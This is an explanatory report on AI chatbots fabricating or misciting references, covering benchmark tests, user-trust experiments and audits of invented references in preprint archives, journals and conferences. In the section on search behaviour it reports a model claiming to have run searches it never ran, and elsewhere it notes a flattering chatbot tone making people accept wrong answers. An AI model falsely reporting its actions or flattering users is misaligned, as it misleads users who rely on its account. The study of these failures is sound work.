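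The task was harder than it looks because in 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was itself a fabrication that had reached print. Some of the gaps may therefore have had no good answer. The prompts also required complete details, including an identifier. Developers have released stronger models since May 2026. Given the steady improvement, these would likely score better but still invent some references.

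### News answers and legal research tools

Tests of chatbots with search measure different things under similar names. In March 2025, the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with errors ranging from a wrong date to an invented link. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* sums up the result as "They're all bad at citing news." Few people use a chatbot to trace an excerpt, so the figure measures attribution rather than everyday accuracy.

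The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC studied more ordinary questions about the news. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), journalists from public broadcasters graded answers from four popular assistants. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers and a serious sourcing problem in 31%. Sourcing problems included missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, so an answer could have one without containing anything invented. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on a July 2026 event, still quotes these figures, although the assistants tested were by then several generations old.

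More recent news tests measure whether chatbots repeat falsehoods already in circulation. NPR and the rating company NewsGuard based their questions on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. However, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims to its staff, in some cases after it had already published corrections. Neither result updates the 45% figure, because these tests measure something different.

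The standard figure for legal research tools, which search a database of real cases before answering, comes from Magesh and colleagues' *Hallucination Free?* (2025). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports it as a hallucination rate of 17% to 33%. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) sets this range beside Walters and Wilder's 55% and 18%, as evidence that fabrication persists even in a setting built to prevent it. The comparison is misleading because Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. Their rates therefore include answers that misread a real case, which Walters and Wilder would not have counted.

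It can be hard to establish even whether a cited case exists. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same legal text against two copies of one national registry, built ten weeks apart. The apparent fabrication rate was 15% to 21% with one copy and 0.1% to 1.1% with the other, and the four systems tested ranked in a different order. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), AI checkers examined 132 genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener, a free database of American law. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them as invented, GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 10.9%.

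### Real pages, unsupported claims

In the leading products with search, wholly invented references have become uncommon, and the larger problem is now citations to sources that don't support the claims. Liu, Jin and colleagues found 23 untraceable citations in 720 medical answers, which suggests this shift. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) report similar evidence in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*. They asked seven "deep research" agents, which run many searches and then write a long report, to find up to 20 papers from before 2005 on how calcium binds to a heart protein. They accessed the agents through the browser, as an ordinary user would.

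The researchers checked every reference by hand. Five of the seven agents, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, fabricated none. But Qwen3.7-Plus, from the Chinese company Alibaba, fabricated 27 of its 60 references, and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, fabricated 20 of 69. Search therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent's references are real. Even the best agent, Opus 4.8, found only 53.7% of the papers that an expert review had used. The test covered one narrow task in one field, so the results for the five agents are encouraging but don't show that they never fabricate references.

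Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that switching on search made no consistent difference. They tested older models through a third-party service, which may have affected how the search worked.

Invented web addresses have lasted longer as a problem than invented papers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* counts an address as invented if it does not work and has no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Its figure of 3% to 13% may therefore include dead links to real pages that the archive never saved. The problem is easy to fix. When the researchers gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of broken links in their final answers fell below 1%.

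Chatbots still get details of references wrong when they can search. In a test by Rao and Callison-Burch, three models with search fabricated only 1.8% of the bibliographic details, but 50.9% of their entries were entirely correct. Having the models revise their entries against the publisher's record raised that share to 78.3%.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with search, checking whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim.

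| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

When Onweller and colleagues let GPT-5.4 use its search tools up to 150 times instead of twice, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine.

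These numbers probably overstate how often chatbots' citations fail. A language model judged the claims and counted uncertain cases as failures, and people reviewed only 50 to 100 of its decisions. The method also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so a link that the chatbot gave for one sentence could be counted as failing to support three others.

Automatic judges can disagree widely about whether a cited source supports a claim. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two of them on the same 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a search tool that summarizes posts on the discussion site Reddit. One found 28.8% of the claims unsupported and the other found 11.0%, but only 8.7% were unsupported according to both. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews on health questions, the automatic judge matched human coders on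 81% of a sample. The study could score only about half of the overviews' 24,060 statements against a cited source.

Error rates also depend on whether a study counts whole answers or individual statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues, who found that 50% to 90% of answers from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The rate for answers can be much higher than the rate for statements because one unsupported statement is enough for an answer to fail. If an answer contains ten statements, each with an independent 5% chance of being unsupported, it has about a 40% chance of failing.

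Tests often record a claim as unsupported when the model had read evidence for it but did not cite that evidence. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a report which stated that the accounting firm PwC's $1 billion investment in AI was about 0.5% of its annual fee income. The cited press release confirms the $1 billion but not the percentage, which came from other documents that the system had read but not cited. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had to back up medical claims with exact quotations. Its quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims, but an automatic judge that searched everything the model had read found full support for 85.1%.

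In a worse case from the Google study, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which was not in any of the cited pages.

### Why a user's rate differs from a test's

Researchers usually test a model through its API, a connection for software, which can produce quite different results from the ordinary website or app. *Sources of Truth* (2026) compared the two using questions about mental health. Through the API, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini used the available search tool in only 50.3% of requests and cited 31 different websites in the whole study, while ChatGPT cited 641 in English alone. Google's and Perplexity's models behaved much more like their products, so no single correction would convert API results into estimates of what users see.

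Users also can't always tell whether a chatbot has run a search. Outside their test of deep research, Romanov and colleagues found that when they requested searches in the browser, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently failed to run them and typically claimed that it had. It answered from memory, but its answers looked like ones based on a search.

Test prompts also differ from real questions. Naser asked for at least eight papers and Xu and colleagues asked for up to 30, while someone asking about naps may want none. People who do want references may be specialists asking about obscure or recent work, where models do worst. People with free accounts may also get a smaller model than the one reported in the news. In the tests by Naser and by Topaz and colleagues, smaller models generally did worse than larger ones from the same developer.

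The risk of citing a fabricated reference depends on how many references someone uses. If a model fabricates 5% of its references and the errors are independent, a student who uses one has a 5% chance of citing something that doesn't exist, and a student who uses 20 has a 64% chance of citing at least one fabricated reference. Errors in real answers tend to cluster by topic, so the true figure could be much lower for a student writing about major depression and higher for one writing about a rare condition.

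Records of real conversations would give a better estimate. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) analyses such records, including 168,510 web addresses that ChatGPT cited. About 5% of these did not appear in its search results. Some may be invented, but others could have come from users' messages or from links on pages that ChatGPT had opened.

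## What a citation does to a reader's trust

When a chatbot links to a page that doesn't support its claim, readers can catch the error by opening the page, but those who don't may take the link as a sign that somebody has checked the answer. Researchers have studied both reactions by showing people the same answers with and without references and by recording what they look at.

Links are a poor guide to accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), a test of chatbots on news questions, Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate (84.7%) but came third for accuracy (93.7%). GPT-5 had the second-highest citation rate (97.8%) and came fifth for accuracy (85.0%).

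### Valid and invalid references

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed each of 4,927 US adults answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. The text came from Google's AI Overviews and was the same for everyone. One group saw it presented as an ordinary search result, and the others saw it presented as AI-generated, either plain or with an added feature such as clickable references. Participants rated on seven-point scales how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into a trust score. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

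| What people saw, compared with a plain AI answer | Change in trust (points) | Change in willingness to share (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same text as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| References added | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Colours marking how certain each passage is | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| An explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |

These effects are small. References raised average trust by about 0.09 points. The result is also less certain than it first looks, because the main calculation treats each person's nine ratings as if they came from nine different people. When Li and Aral randomly reshuffled the group assignments, chance alone produced an effect on trust this large about 3% of the time. By the same check, the slightly higher trust in ordinary search could easily be due to chance.

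To test the effect of invalid references, Li and Aral replaced one link in each of seven answers, using a broken link in five and a link to an irrelevant page in two. Everyone in the reference group saw some answers with a bad link and some without. Trust was 0.02 points lower with a bad link, a difference indistinguishable from zero, and willingness to share hardly changed either. People with references spent about six seconds longer on each answer, but Li and Aral found no sign that they noticed the bad links.

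The finding is well supported for broken links. For irrelevant pages, which are closer to the unsupported citations now common, the evidence comes from two answers, and the margin of error is about 0.13 points either way. That margin is larger than the whole benefit of having references, so irrelevant links could have cancelled the benefit without the experiment detecting it.

One of Google's original answers was wrong. When asked how governments can fight inflation, the AI Overview included higher spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article with "Deflation" in the title. References significantly raised trust in this answer too.

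The effect varies with the question. Li and Aral found a clear rise in trust for only three of their nine topics, and none for vaccines or climate change. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, compared several ways of explaining an answer and found that naming the source raised trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions. On subjective questions, people largely ignored it.

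### Why a smaller experiment found otherwise

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences and showed them with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got valid citations, which were the top Google results for the text of the answer. Others got links chosen at random from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

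In a study by Ding and colleagues, trust averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for those with one and 8.17 for those with five. The difference between one and five could be chance, so one citation seems to produce most of the gain. Participants trusted random citations less than valid ones. After adjusting for demographics, valid citations added 0.39 points and random ones about 0.13. The abstract states that citations raised trust even when they were random, but a gain of 0.13 is small enough to be chance.

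Li and Aral found almost no penalty for bad links, and differences between their experiment and that of Ding and colleagues might explain why the results disagree. Li and Aral spoiled only one link in an answer, whereas Ding and colleagues made every citation random. Most of Li and Aral's bad links were broken, which participants could discover only by clicking. In Ding's experiment, the web address appeared when a participant moved the mouse over the citation. Ding's participants had also chosen the questions themselves, so they could probably recognize an irrelevant address.

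Few participants checked the citations, though all of this assumes that they did. They moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or 9.8%. If only the people who checked had lost trust, they would have had to rate those answers about 2.7 points lower each to reduce the average by 0.27. The random-citation answers that people checked averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. Most of the 0.27-point gap must therefore come from answers that nobody checked, unless the website failed to record many of the checks.

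A simpler explanation is that the groups differed by chance. Only 87 people saw random citations and 110 saw valid ones. Each person gave up to ten ratings, which the analysis counted separately, so a few strict raters in one group could have produced much of the difference. Li and Aral avoided this problem by comparing how the same person rated answers with good links and answers with bad ones. Their result is better evidence on broken links, but the effect of plainly irrelevant links is still unknown.

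### How often people look

The 9.8% figure overstates how often Ding's participants verified anything, because moving the mouse over a citation showed only its address. Only 83 of the 197 people who saw citations looked at any of them.

People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues interpret this correlation as doubt leading people to check, but people may instead start to doubt an answer because of what they find, or an obscure question could produce both the doubt and the checking. After looking at a random citation, participants did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less, which suggests that what they found had little lasting effect on their trust.

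Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded in more detail how people check a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer that was wrong half of the time. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the wrong one was Asian elephants. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

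Most participants checked either every answer or none. 82 consulted non-AI pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Participants who trusted chatbots more checked less, and participants overall were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. When they did check, only 1% of the non-AI pages they visited were ones the chatbot had linked to. They checked far more often than Ding's participants, perhaps because each question came with a "Web Search" button and they had just installed software to track their browsing.

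Design may be part of the reason links go unused. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) examined 1,517 references in nine chatbots and concluded that current designs often reduce them to "static decorations". A link can also reassure someone who never opens it. A 17-year-old user interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) said that a link makes it seem "like they actually went in and did research".

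In a survey of 1,000 regular users by the same team, 94.7% reported verifying chatbots' answers sometimes but not always, which could mean checking only one answer in ten. Specialists also take references on trust. Xu and colleagues found that 41.5% of the researchers they surveyed copied reference entries into their papers without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers did not inspect references thoroughly.

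### Acting on a wrong answer

A person can distrust an answer and still follow it, so experiments that record decisions are better evidence of harm than ratings of trust. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered directly and gave no sources.

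People using the AI tool took an average of 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes for those using the search engine, and the two groups were about equally accurate on four easy comparisons. For the fifth comparison, the researchers picked a car whose cargo space the model often got wrong. In that comparison, 93% of the search engine group chose correctly, compared with 47% of the AI group.

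The second group's choices depended entirely on the figures the tool gave them. Of the 30 people who asked it a single question, 23 got false figures and chose the wrong car, while seven got correct figures and chose the right one. All 11 people who asked four or more questions got correct figures. Nobody who received a wrong answer went back to check a particular car or measurement. Afterwards, the two groups rated their tools equally reliable.

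This is clear evidence of overreliance, because asking another question would often have exposed the error. The 47% is not an estimate for current products, because the model is obsolete and the researchers chose the question to make it fail.

A chatbot's tone can matter too. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, half of the participants talked to a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of participants who had a neutral chatbot. The evidence for this is moderate, because the team tested many factors, and the warm tone had no clear effect on how many questions people got right.

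In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Yazan and colleagues, people with access to AI checked other sources less and did worse on medical questions than people without it. In a trial at the University of Oxford, Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 people to work out what might be wrong in written medical scenarios and what to do about it. The three chatbots in the trial, all now old, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did no better than a control group who could use any source they liked.

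Much of the failure in the Oxford trial came from the conversations between users and the chatbot. Users left out details the chatbot needed and did not always choose the right suggestion when it appeared among others. Invented facts were therefore only part of the problem, and a chatbot's score when tested alone is a poor guide to how well people will do with it.

Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a University of California San Diego study in which 70 people read either original product reviews or chatbot summaries of them. Participants said whether they would buy the product but spent no money. Those who read summaries of positive reviews said they would buy it 83.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the originals.

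The article also reports that the chatbots "hallucinated" 60% of the time when asked about the reviews, which is probably a mix-up. The preprint, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), gives a similar figure, 57.33%, for questions about material that postdates the models' training, and its fact-checking task used news rather than reviews. The relevant finding for shoppers is that summaries changed the sentiment of the original text, in 21.86% of cases according to the preprint and 26.5% according to Live Science. The study is therefore better evidence about slanted summaries than about fabrication.

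Wrong answers had no serious consequences for the participants in any of these experiments. Li and Aral paid people a flat $2.40 and warned them at the start that some of the information might be fictitious. Participants in the car experiment didn't have to drive the car. Someone choosing a dose of medicine for a child might check much more carefully. But someone who has had months of good answers from the same chatbot might check less, and a 15-minute experiment can't reproduce that habit.

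Random assignment shows whether a feature such as a link changes what otherwise similar people believe or choose, but not how often people outside the experiment act on a fabrication or how badly doing so harms them.

Higher stakes may make people warier of a chatbot's answers without making them better at telling true from false. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. People rated the medical answers as less accurate than the others, whether those answers were right or wrong. They showed no sign of being better at spotting a starting dose five times too high than at spotting bad advice about watering.

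### Warnings and confidence marks

General warnings are easy to add, but the evidence for them is mixed. Li and Aral showed one group an explanation of the strengths and weaknesses of AI search, including misrepresented facts. It made no difference to trust on average, and it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. The text was partly reassuring, so it was not a pure test of a warning. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment which found that warnings helped people tell fabricated answers from genuine ones.

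Marking particular statements can help readers more. In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues had 120 people compare cars using a tool based on GPT-3, an even older model. For some participants, the tool highlighted in red any measurement the model had given a probability of 50% or less. When the tool's first answer was likely to be wrong, 26% of people chose the right car without highlighting, compared with 53% who saw red highlighting and 58% who saw low-confidence figures in red and high-confidence ones in green.

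The highlighting worked because it prompted people to ask again. Among people who began this last task by asking for a direct comparison, 15 of the 31 with highlighting made a useful follow-up query, compared with almost none of those without it.

However, the experiment's conditions were ideal for the marks. The researchers supplied the model with correct measurements for everything except the first query of the final task, so red marks tended to appear where there was an error, and asking again usually produced the correct answer. A real chatbot can give a wrong answer with high confidence and repeat it when asked again.

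Warren and colleagues randomly labelled right and wrong answers as "high" or "low" confidence. The labels affected people's ratings of accuracy as much as whether the answers were right. On a five-point scale, high-confidence answers averaged 3.77 and low-confidence ones 3.62, the same averages as for right and wrong answers respectively.

People also disagree about what confidence means. Some of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that came from its source. One assumed high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so there was no need to check it. A confidence mark would make that person's overreliance worse.

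Even accurate marks can make readers distrust correct information. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting also lowered trust, even when green marks on well-supported passages appeared alongside orange marks on doubtful ones. Some of that loss may have been justified, because Li and Aral used orange for claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online.

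### Evidence beside the answer and required checks

Since few people open links, designers can put the evidence where readers will see it. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested this for chatbots that analyse data. Clicking a citation opened a window with the steps and results behind the claim. People tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation, and incorrect claims as less accurate. This is a much better result than raising trust in both, as an ordinary link can do. However, the experiments did not measure whether people acted on the claims.

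Nahar and colleagues ran a similar experiment with ordinary questions. They showed 560 people nine answers each, of which three were true, three contained a subtle fabrication and three a major one. One group saw only the answers, and another saw the top three Google results beside each answer. A third group had to run a search and upload a screenshot of the results. Everyone rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5.

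| Type of answer | No search results | Results shown | Search required |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Subtle fabrication | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major fabrication | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

With no search results, people rated true answers only 0.32 points higher than subtly false ones. Showing results widened the gap to 0.62 points, and requiring a search widened it to 0.74. Even then, people rated the subtly false answers above the middle of the scale, so many readers would still have believed them.

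Requiring people to search did not make them better at detecting fabrications than showing them the results, but it did lead them to give true answers more credit and feel more confident in that judgement. For most purposes, showing the results achieves much of the benefit with far less effort. A required search may be worth the extra effort where rejecting a correct answer can also do harm, as in medicine.

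Both methods depend on what the search returns. In this experiment, about 91% of the search results included a correct answer. But Yazan and colleagues made most of their questions hard by choosing topics on which online sources conflicted, and participants who visited more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. Those who consulted a second AI tool did somewhat better, mainly because it helped them accept answers that were already right. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true. Telling people to check is therefore good advice only when reliable pages are easy to find.

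Companies may also have little reason to adopt the remedies that work. In a study by Nahar and colleagues, participants who saw no search results gave the chatbot an average overall rating of 3.55 out of 5, while the two groups that saw them rated it about 3.3. The search results helped people notice the chatbot's errors, so they liked it less. Companies have more reason to add plain links, which raise trust slightly whether or not they work.

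## Invented references in research papers, libraries and archives

When researchers paste a chatbot's references into a paper without checking them, others can search for the invented ones later. Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025 for *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (May 2026).

The papers came from four archives. Three mainly hold preprints, which are papers that authors post before other experts have reviewed them: arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (life sciences) and SSRN (social sciences). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical articles, and the team used a random tenth of those it could download.

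### Counting the excess

The check had three steps. A program first searched for each reference's title in two large open databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for small differences in spelling. For titles it couldn't find, a language model removed items that weren't academic works, such as news articles, and extracted garbled titles again for a second search. The program then searched Google Scholar for the remaining 1.54% of the references, and counted a reference as real if Google Scholar listed the paper itself or if the title appeared in at least three other works. One mention wasn't enough, because Google Scholar can create an entry for a work that exists only in somebody's reference list.

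Many of the remaining unmatched references were real. Even before ChatGPT, a small and fairly steady share of references had no match. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the share in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, as the method's normal error and count only the excess.

Suppose an archive receives a million references a month. In November 2022, 3,000 of them match nothing, and in August 2025, 7,000 do. If the matching method still makes the same errors, it accounts for 3,000 of the later group. The other 4,000, or 0.4% of all references that month, are the estimated fabrications. This calculation can't identify which of the 7,000 are fabricated, but it implies that an unmatched reference picked at random has a 57% chance (4,000 in 7,000) of being fabricated, which people can test by hand.

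The real calculation also allows for the journal or conference that each reference names, since the databases cover some much better than others. The estimated number of fabrications in month *t* is then

*N*ₜ = *R*ₜ × *ε*ₜ

where *R*ₜ is the number of references that month and *ε*ₜ is the rise in the unmatched share since November 2022.

| Archive | References checked | Estimated share fabricated, August 2025 | Roughly one in |
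|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 256 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 476 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 52 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 370 |

The team estimates 146,932 fabricated references across the four archives for all of 2025. This can fairly be read as roughly 150,000, because the team projected the last months of the year from an exponential curve, which would overshoot if growth had slowed. The PubMed Central part also rests on the one-tenth sample, so the team must have scaled it up.

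### Other reasons for a rise

The unmatched share could be growing for reasons other than chatbots. Authors might be citing more obscure journals, or more work in languages that the databases cover badly. The team did find real foreign-language papers among the unmatched references in PubMed Central, so it dropped references to any journal that appeared fewer than ten times in its data before 2023. This may also have removed some fabrications. The mix of papers could also have changed, since SSRN has taken in many medical papers in recent years, but the rise looks the same when the team counts only social science. It also looks the same under looser and stricter rules for matching titles.

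The hand check is the best answer to these doubts. Eight students searched the web, without using language models, for 100 unmatched references from each archive, all from the third quarter of 2025. In all four archives, the share they judged fabricated agreed with the predicted share within the margin of error, though with only 100 references that margin is about ten percentage points either way. Still, if the rise had come mostly from missing database entries, the students would have found far more real papers.

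The students could not establish who invented the missing works. Paper mills, which are businesses that sell ready-made papers, can invent references without any software, and growth in their trade would also add to the excess. The evidence that chatbots invented them is indirect. arXiv subfields with more AI-written text also have more fabricated references (a correlation of 0.44, or 0.36 with a second way of detecting AI text), and so do individual papers with more AI-written text. The steep rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. That delay is consistent with researchers adopting chatbots gradually, but also with other explanations. Paper mills presumably use chatbots by now. Chatbots are the most likely source of most of the excess, but the method can't show whether a chatbot invented any particular reference.

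The estimate also leaves out the 18.2% of references that gave no title, which the team had to skip. Recent models often add invented co-authors to a real title, and these references count as real because the team matched them by title. The method misses real papers cited for claims they don't support. preLights' *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a commentary on the study, calls the estimated total "just the tip of the iceberg".

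### A few in each paper

Zhao and colleagues found that most of the increase came from papers in which only a small fraction of the references were unmatched. The fabrications were spread across many authors, so journals can't simply deal with a few careless ones individually.

To see who writes these papers, the team paired each one with a paper from the same field and month that had no unmatched references. Senior authors on the affected papers had published less before 2023 than their counterparts, but by 2025 they had nearly caught up. Papers with one or a few authors had higher fabrication rates than papers with many. The team thinks chatbots have made it much easier for less established researchers to produce papers. Another possible explanation is that people who publish in a hurry check their work less, whatever tools they use, and papers with few authors have fewer people to notice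 a mistake.

Fabricated references name real researchers less often than sound references do. The real researchers they name tend to have more papers, more citations and men's names. This fits the explanation that models fabricate references by joining likely surnames to likely titles, since prominent names appear most often in their training data. The finding on productivity is a little shaky, though, because the team looked up authors by name, and the papers of several people with the same name can be counted as one person's. The team kept only papers close in subject to the citing one, which reduces the problem without removing it.

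*The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) reports that invented researchers named Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen keep appearing in the academic record.

### From preprint to journal

arXiv's moderators screen submissions but don't review them as a journal would. They may judge a paper by its title and abstract and never look at the references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 submissions that arXiv had rejected between January 2022 and August 2025, and these did contain fabricated references at a higher rate than accepted ones. But 78.8% of all fabricated references were in papers that got through.

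Journals have more chances to catch invented references, since editors, reviewers and copy-editors all handle the text. The team compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. The sample included only papers that journals had accepted, so it would not show whether editors had rejected others because of their references.

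A journal's prestige offers only limited protection against invented references. In PubMed Central, the rate was clearly higher in the tenth of journals with the least-cited papers and clearly lower in the tenth with the most-cited papers. Among the journals in between, it varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no steady trend.

### Two audits of PubMed Central

Topaz's team, which ran the test of 26 models, also audited 2.5 million PubMed Central papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter in *The Lancet*, reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of the papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

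Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes the rise in fabricated references as 12-fold, but the share of affected papers rose about tenfold. The 12-fold figure comes from two other rates, about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 51.3 in late 2025, which appear to count references rather than affected papers.

The audit's rates are far below those of Zhao and colleagues. The 51.3 works out at about 0.013% of the references checked, whereas Zhao's team estimated 0.27% for the same archive a few months earlier, roughly 20 times as much. The main reason is probably that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that PubMed assigns to each paper it lists. They looked for cases where the number and the title didn't match, and set aside the 23% of references without a number, which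 they describe as mostly websites, books and reports. An invented paper has no number of its own, so many fabrications would have been among the references they set aside.

In exchange, the audit offers more certainty about individual references. Each one it counted was missing from four databases, and three reviewers who checked a sample of 500 entries found that the system had classified 91% of them correctly. Its count is a firm minimum, and its trend agrees with Zhao's.

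### Checking conference papers by hand

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. A program extracted 741,656 references from the papers and checked those that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's own conferences. It flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers as suspect because their titles had no close match in the databases.

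The team then checked all 2,950 papers by hand, stopping at the first fabricated reference in each. It confirmed fabricated references in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the latest conference, 154 papers were affected, or 3.7%. More than 100 of these were in the main programme or its companion volume, *Findings*, rather than in workshops. The team counted a reference as fabricated if no such paper existed, or if a similar paper existed but at least two details, such as the title and the authors, were wrong. Some of the 295 papers may therefore have contained only corrupted references to real papers.

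| Suspect references in the paper | Papers flagged | Papers with a confirmed fabrication | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 41% |
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 | 77% |

Only a tenth of the flagged papers contained a fabrication, so an unmatched reference proves little by itself. Counting flagged papers also hid the trend, because the share of papers with a suspect reference rose only from 14% to 18% between the two years, while the share with a confirmed fabrication rose ninefold.

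These numbers are lower than arXiv's rate implies. An arXiv paper has about 40 references, so a rate of 0.39% means about one fabricated reference for every six papers. Even if each affected paper had two, about 8% of papers would be affected, slightly more than double the share at EMNLP. Sakai and colleagues call their count a lower bound, because they checked only references that named certain outlets and gave authors the benefit of the doubt. The papers they studied had also passed peer review, and arXiv has a different mix of fields.

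GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, scanned papers from two machine-learning conferences and reported more than 50 fabricated references at ICLR 2026 and 100 in papers accepted by NeurIPS for 2025. The scans drew attention to the problem at the field's most competitive conferences, but they are less useful for measuring it, because the company has a commercial reason to look for striking examples and it reported counts rather than rates. The counts also depend on what qualifies as fabricated. Ansari sorted NeurIPS citations and found that not all were complete inventions.

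### How inventions travel

A fabricated reference in print can mislead people who have never used a chatbot. Authors often copy references from earlier papers, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works on Google Scholar that exist only in other papers' reference lists. Anyone who searches for such a title gets a result, and may take it as confirmation that the work exists. Sakai and colleagues point out that an author can pick up a fabricated reference from Google Scholar or reference-management software, so finding one in a paper doesn't prove that the author used a chatbot.

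Zhao's team also worries that future models will learn invented references from published papers. Topaz's team tested 26 models and found that they almost never reproduced fabricated references that had already been published, which is some evidence against this for one-off fabrications. For now, invented references seem more likely to spread when people copy them or search tools retrieve them.

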